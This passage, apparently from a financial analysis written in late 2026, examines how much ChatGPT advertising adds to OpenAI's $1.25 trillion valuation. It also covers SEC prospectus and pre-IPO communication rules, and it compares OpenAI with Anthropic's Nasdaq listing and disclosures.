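*Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) gives the July figure, and *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) gives the mid-September figures. The September article also gives OpenAI's previous valuation as $730 billion, which is the March valuation before the $122 billion of new money. With that money included, the valuation was $852 billion. A valuation of $1.5 trillion would be about double the $730 billion figure and 76% above the $852 billion one.

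OpenAI had received $11 billion of the current round by 6 November and could raise up to $9 billion more, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In December EconoTimes reported that the company had lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it expected, and that the round was still open. In the latest report, on 4 December, the Financial Times said OpenAI was struggling to raise even $20 billion (cited by Forlini).

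The missing $9 billion would cover only about ten weeks of OpenAI's expected cash burn, and a source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. The slow round is more worrying as a sign of what investors will pay. A full $20 billion would buy 1.6% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, so a few buyers of a small stake set a price for everyone else's shares that IPO investors don't have to accept.

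### What the ads are worth at today's size

A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times OpenAI's November revenue run rate of $50 billion a year. It is 31 times the company's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion multiplied by four.

Advertising companies usually have lower multiples. For most of 2025, Meta was worth roughly 8 to 10 times its yearly revenue, while Snap, the less profitable owner of Snapchat, was worth about 3 times. Share prices have moved since then, so a multiple of 10 is only a rough figure for a strong advertising company. At its third-quarter pace, Meta's revenue would be $258 billion a year, and a multiple of 10 would put its market value at about $2.6 trillion.

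| Multiple | Value of ads at $2 billion a year | Share of $1.25 trillion | Ad revenue needed for a tenth of the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, like Snap in 2025 | $6 billion | 0.5% | $42 billion |
| 10, a strong ad company | $20 billion | 1.6% | $12.5 billion |
| 25, like OpenAI as a whole | $50 billion | 4% | $5 billion |

At a multiple of 10, ad revenue would have to be more than six times its pre-holiday run rate to account for a tenth of the valuation. The last row gives a higher value, but it assumes investors expect ads to grow as fast as the rest of OpenAI and eventually to be as profitable. The middle row's value falls to $8 billion if it is calculated from ads' probable 2026 revenue of about $0.8 billion.

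### How growth changes the answer

Those figures are a bit unfair to ads, because a multiple of 10 suits a large company with moderate growth, and ChatGPT's ad revenue doubled in three months. Investors can instead estimate what the ads will earn in 2030, apply a mature company's multiple to that revenue, and convert the result to today's money:

Value today = (2030 revenue × multiple) ÷ (1 + required return)^4

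The required return is the yearly gain that investors want in exchange for the risk. The table assumes 12% and a multiple of 10.

| Ad revenue in 2030 | Value in 2030 | Value today | Share of $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | $110 billion | $70 billion | 6% |
| $25 billion | $250 billion | $159 billion | 13% |
| $50 billion | $500 billion | $318 billion | 25% |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | $636 billion | 51% |

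Advertising could therefore justify anything from a small part of the valuation to half of it, depending on the forecast for a business that is ten months old. If ad revenue reaches $25 billion in 2030, a more realistic figure than OpenAI's $100 billion, the ad business is worth $159 billion, eight times its value at today's size. A cautious investor who wanted a 20% return would value it at $121 billion.

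The rest of the company should be valued the same way. OpenAI has forecast total revenue of $284 billion in 2030, of which about $184 billion would come from sources other than ads. At the same multiple and required return, that $184 billion is worth $1.17 trillion today. This leaves a valuation gap of only about $80 billion, which ads would fill with roughly $13 billion of revenue in 2030.

That is comfortable only if the other revenue lines meet their forecast. If they fall 20% short, the gap grows to about $315 billion, and ads would need to earn $50 billion a year to fill it. The estimate also leaves out the new shares OpenAI will probably issue to pay for its losses, which would spread the same value over more owners. An investor deciding whether to buy at a $1.25 trillion valuation should spend much more time on enterprise sales than on ads.

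### Why investors may still want the ads

Ads let OpenAI earn from the large majority of users who don't subscribe. With 1.2 billion weekly users, each extra dollar of annual ad revenue per user adds $1.2 billion a year, or $12 billion of value at 10 times revenue. OpenAI already has the audience that most new advertising businesses lack.

Mature advertising businesses can also be very profitable. In 2024 Meta had an operating margin of 42%, so it kept 42 cents of each dollar of revenue after operating costs. High margins are the main reason such a company can be valued at 10 times its revenue. If it keeps 40 cents of each dollar and investors pay 25 times operating profit, they are paying 10 times revenue.

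Ads are also part of OpenAI's pitch to investors. Wheatley wrote in June that they were projected to become the company's largest source of revenue by the end of the decade.

The sceptics' best reply is that a chatbot has to compute a new answer each time, which costs far more than showing someone a friend's holiday photos. If the cost of free answers reduces the margin on ChatGPT ads to 10%, the same valuation of 25 times profit is only 2.5 times revenue, and today's ad business would be worth $5 billion. OpenAI has not published this margin, which matters as much to the valuation as the growth rate.

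Sceptics can also point out that between September and December, the run rate for ads rose from about $1 billion to at least $2 billion, but OpenAI cut its target valuation by $150 billion. The ads may have kept the cut from being larger. But even at 25 times revenue, an extra $1 billion of ad revenue adds only $25 billion to the valuation, so ads were unlikely to outweigh doubts about the rest of the company.

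Ads could lower OpenAI's total valuation if users distrust them. If that distrust made the rest of the company worth 1.6% less, the loss would cancel out the $20 billion that ads add.

### What a prospectus would settle

IPO investors will have better evidence than run rates, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) normally requires a company of OpenAI's size to include three years of audited income statements in its prospectus. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 have already leaked. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, but they include no ad revenue because ads had not started yet.

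The listing date affects how much investors will learn. If OpenAI lists after mid-February 2027, it will need audited figures for 2026, which cover the first eleven months of ads. If it lists after about mid-May, it will also need unaudited figures for the first quarter of 2027, which would show ad spending after the holidays.

| Question about ads | What OpenAI must disclose | What investors might still not learn |
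|---|---|---|
| How much do they earn? | Revenue split into meaningful categories | The ad figure, if OpenAI combines it with subscriptions |
| What does "run rate" mean? | A definition and method for any such measure it uses | Older run rates recalculated by that method |
| Are they profitable? | Profit or loss for each major segment | The cost of free answers |
| What could go wrong? | The main risks to the business | How likely each risk is |

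OpenAI will probably report ad revenue separately. Accounting rules require companies to split revenue into types that show how the economy affects each one, and pay-per-click ads behave differently from monthly subscriptions. But companies can combine small amounts, and ads will probably be less than 3% of OpenAI's 2026 revenue. Omitting a separate figure would still be awkward because OpenAI has publicly called advertising a pillar, and SEC staff could ask about the omission. The staff's letters to the company normally become public some weeks after the IPO.

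Investors are less likely to learn how much profit OpenAI makes on ads. A company generally has to report a part of its business separately if managers run it as its own operation and it accounts for at least 10% of the company's revenue, profits or assets. Ads bring in well under 10% of OpenAI's revenue.

The prospectus probably won't include the $100 billion forecast for 2030 either. US law gives listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts, but not over forecasts made in an IPO. Shareholders can also sue a company over a serious error in its final IPO documents, even if the error was honest. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to be more careful in its prospectus than in a blog post.

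The SEC's review does not guarantee that a prospectus is accurate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the regulator has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Auditors check the accounts but not the number of weekly users or advertisers.

### What OpenAI may say before it lists

The Securities Act of 1933 limits how companies promote shares before investors have a prospectus. OpenAI's June submission was a confidential draft, which does not count as a filing under the Act, although news reports call it one. Until OpenAI files publicly, it can discuss the IPO with large institutions to test demand, but it cannot offer IPO shares to the general public. After the public filing, its executives can promote the shares in meetings, but the company generally has to make written offers through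 the prospectus. OpenAI can complete sales only after the SEC declares the registration effective.

SEC Rule 135 allows a company to announce that it plans an IPO if it keeps to a few basic facts. In its notice of 1 June, Anthropic (2026) named the type of shares, said it had not set their number or price, and added that the notice was not an offer.

Rule 169 makes a separate exception for ordinary business news. A company preparing for its first listing can keep publishing factual information about its business if it has published the same kind of information before, in a similar way, and intends it for customers and suppliers rather than investors. The rule does not cover forecasts.

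OpenAI's August post seems to be the kind of news this exception is meant for. The company told advertisers about its past growth and new tools, and did not mention an IPO. The post's line about a diversified business would also interest investors, but companies often describe themselves that way to customers.

A company that says too much before its IPO can face fairly mild consequences. Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's 2004 IPO, and Google added the text to its prospectus. The SEC can also make a company delay its share sale.

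OpenAI may say less about advertising in the months before the IPO, including in reply to critics. That silence would not be evidence that ad sales had fallen. New milestones could still appear, and the same questions about run rates would apply to them.

### Anthropic's listing without ads

Anthropic, which sells no ads, is the closest comparison. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

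| Moment | Share price | Change from $83 |
|---|---|---|
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | +34% |
| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | +17% |
| 4 December | About $120 | +45% |

The first-day prices come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026), which notes that the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day. Someone who bought at the first trade had lost 13% by the close but was ahead by early December, though the shares had been trading for only two weeks by then.

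Anthropic's market value is less clear than its share price. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) used the first day's closing price, while *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) gave $1.6 trillion two days later. The higher figure may include shares that employees have a right to receive later. The share count implied by Bhuiyan's figure gives a value of about $1.6 trillion at the 4 December price.

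Anthropic's prospectus divides its revenue into two types. In the first nine months of 2026, usage-based payments provided 79% and subscriptions provided 21%, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Rijo (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the filing has "no ad tier, no sponsored answer and no audience product". OpenAI could add advertising as a third type in a similar breakdown.

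Anthropic's disclosures suggest what OpenAI might have to reveal. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, and it could lose that revenue by enforcing them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. For OpenAI's ads, the equivalent disclosures would be the share of spending from the biggest advertisers, the revenue from ads that broke its policies, and the effect of falling prices per click.

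The filing also made it possible to check Anthropic's run rates. Before it came out, an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* complained that the company's numbers were "all over the place" and that nobody knew how it tracked them. Anthropic had reported a run rate of more than $65 billion in July, and Sacra estimates $80 billion for the end of October. Steady growth between the two would give about $67 billion in mid-August, the middle of the third quarter. Anthropic's reported revenue for that quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, though its audited figures stop at 2025. The July run rate was sound, and OpenAI's prospectus could make it possible to check the $1 billion from ads in the same way.

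Anthropic reported an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter, excluding share-based pay and donation costs. Including them, it had an operating loss of $567 million. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year came from revaluing convertible notes because the company had become more valuable (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so the operating result is a better guide to the business. Anthropic's filing doesn't separate the cost of serving customers from other computing expenses, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's prospectus will isolate the cost of free users.

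When Anthropic submitted its draft IPO registration in June, EMARKETER analyst Nate Elliott said the IPO would show whether the market saw AI as a consumer or an enterprise business, MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported. Investors have now paid a high price for Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses and has no ads. That price may reflect the company's finances rather than a dislike of advertising. Anthropic has come far closer than OpenAI to covering its costs, and earlier in 2026 PitchBook (2026) calculated that it had 37 cents of annualized revenue for each dollar of capital, compared with 16 cents at OpenAI.

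A $1.6 trillion valuation is 20 times Anthropic's $80 billion revenue run rate, a lower multiple than OpenAI's 25. At a multiple of 20, OpenAI would be worth $1 trillion. But the two companies count partner sales differently. If the nearly $70 billion reported in September fairly restates OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, a multiple of 20 gives about $1.4 trillion, the valuation OpenAI wanted that month. The accounting method therefore changes OpenAI's value in this comparison by about $400 billion, 20 times what its ads are worth at 10 times ad revenue.
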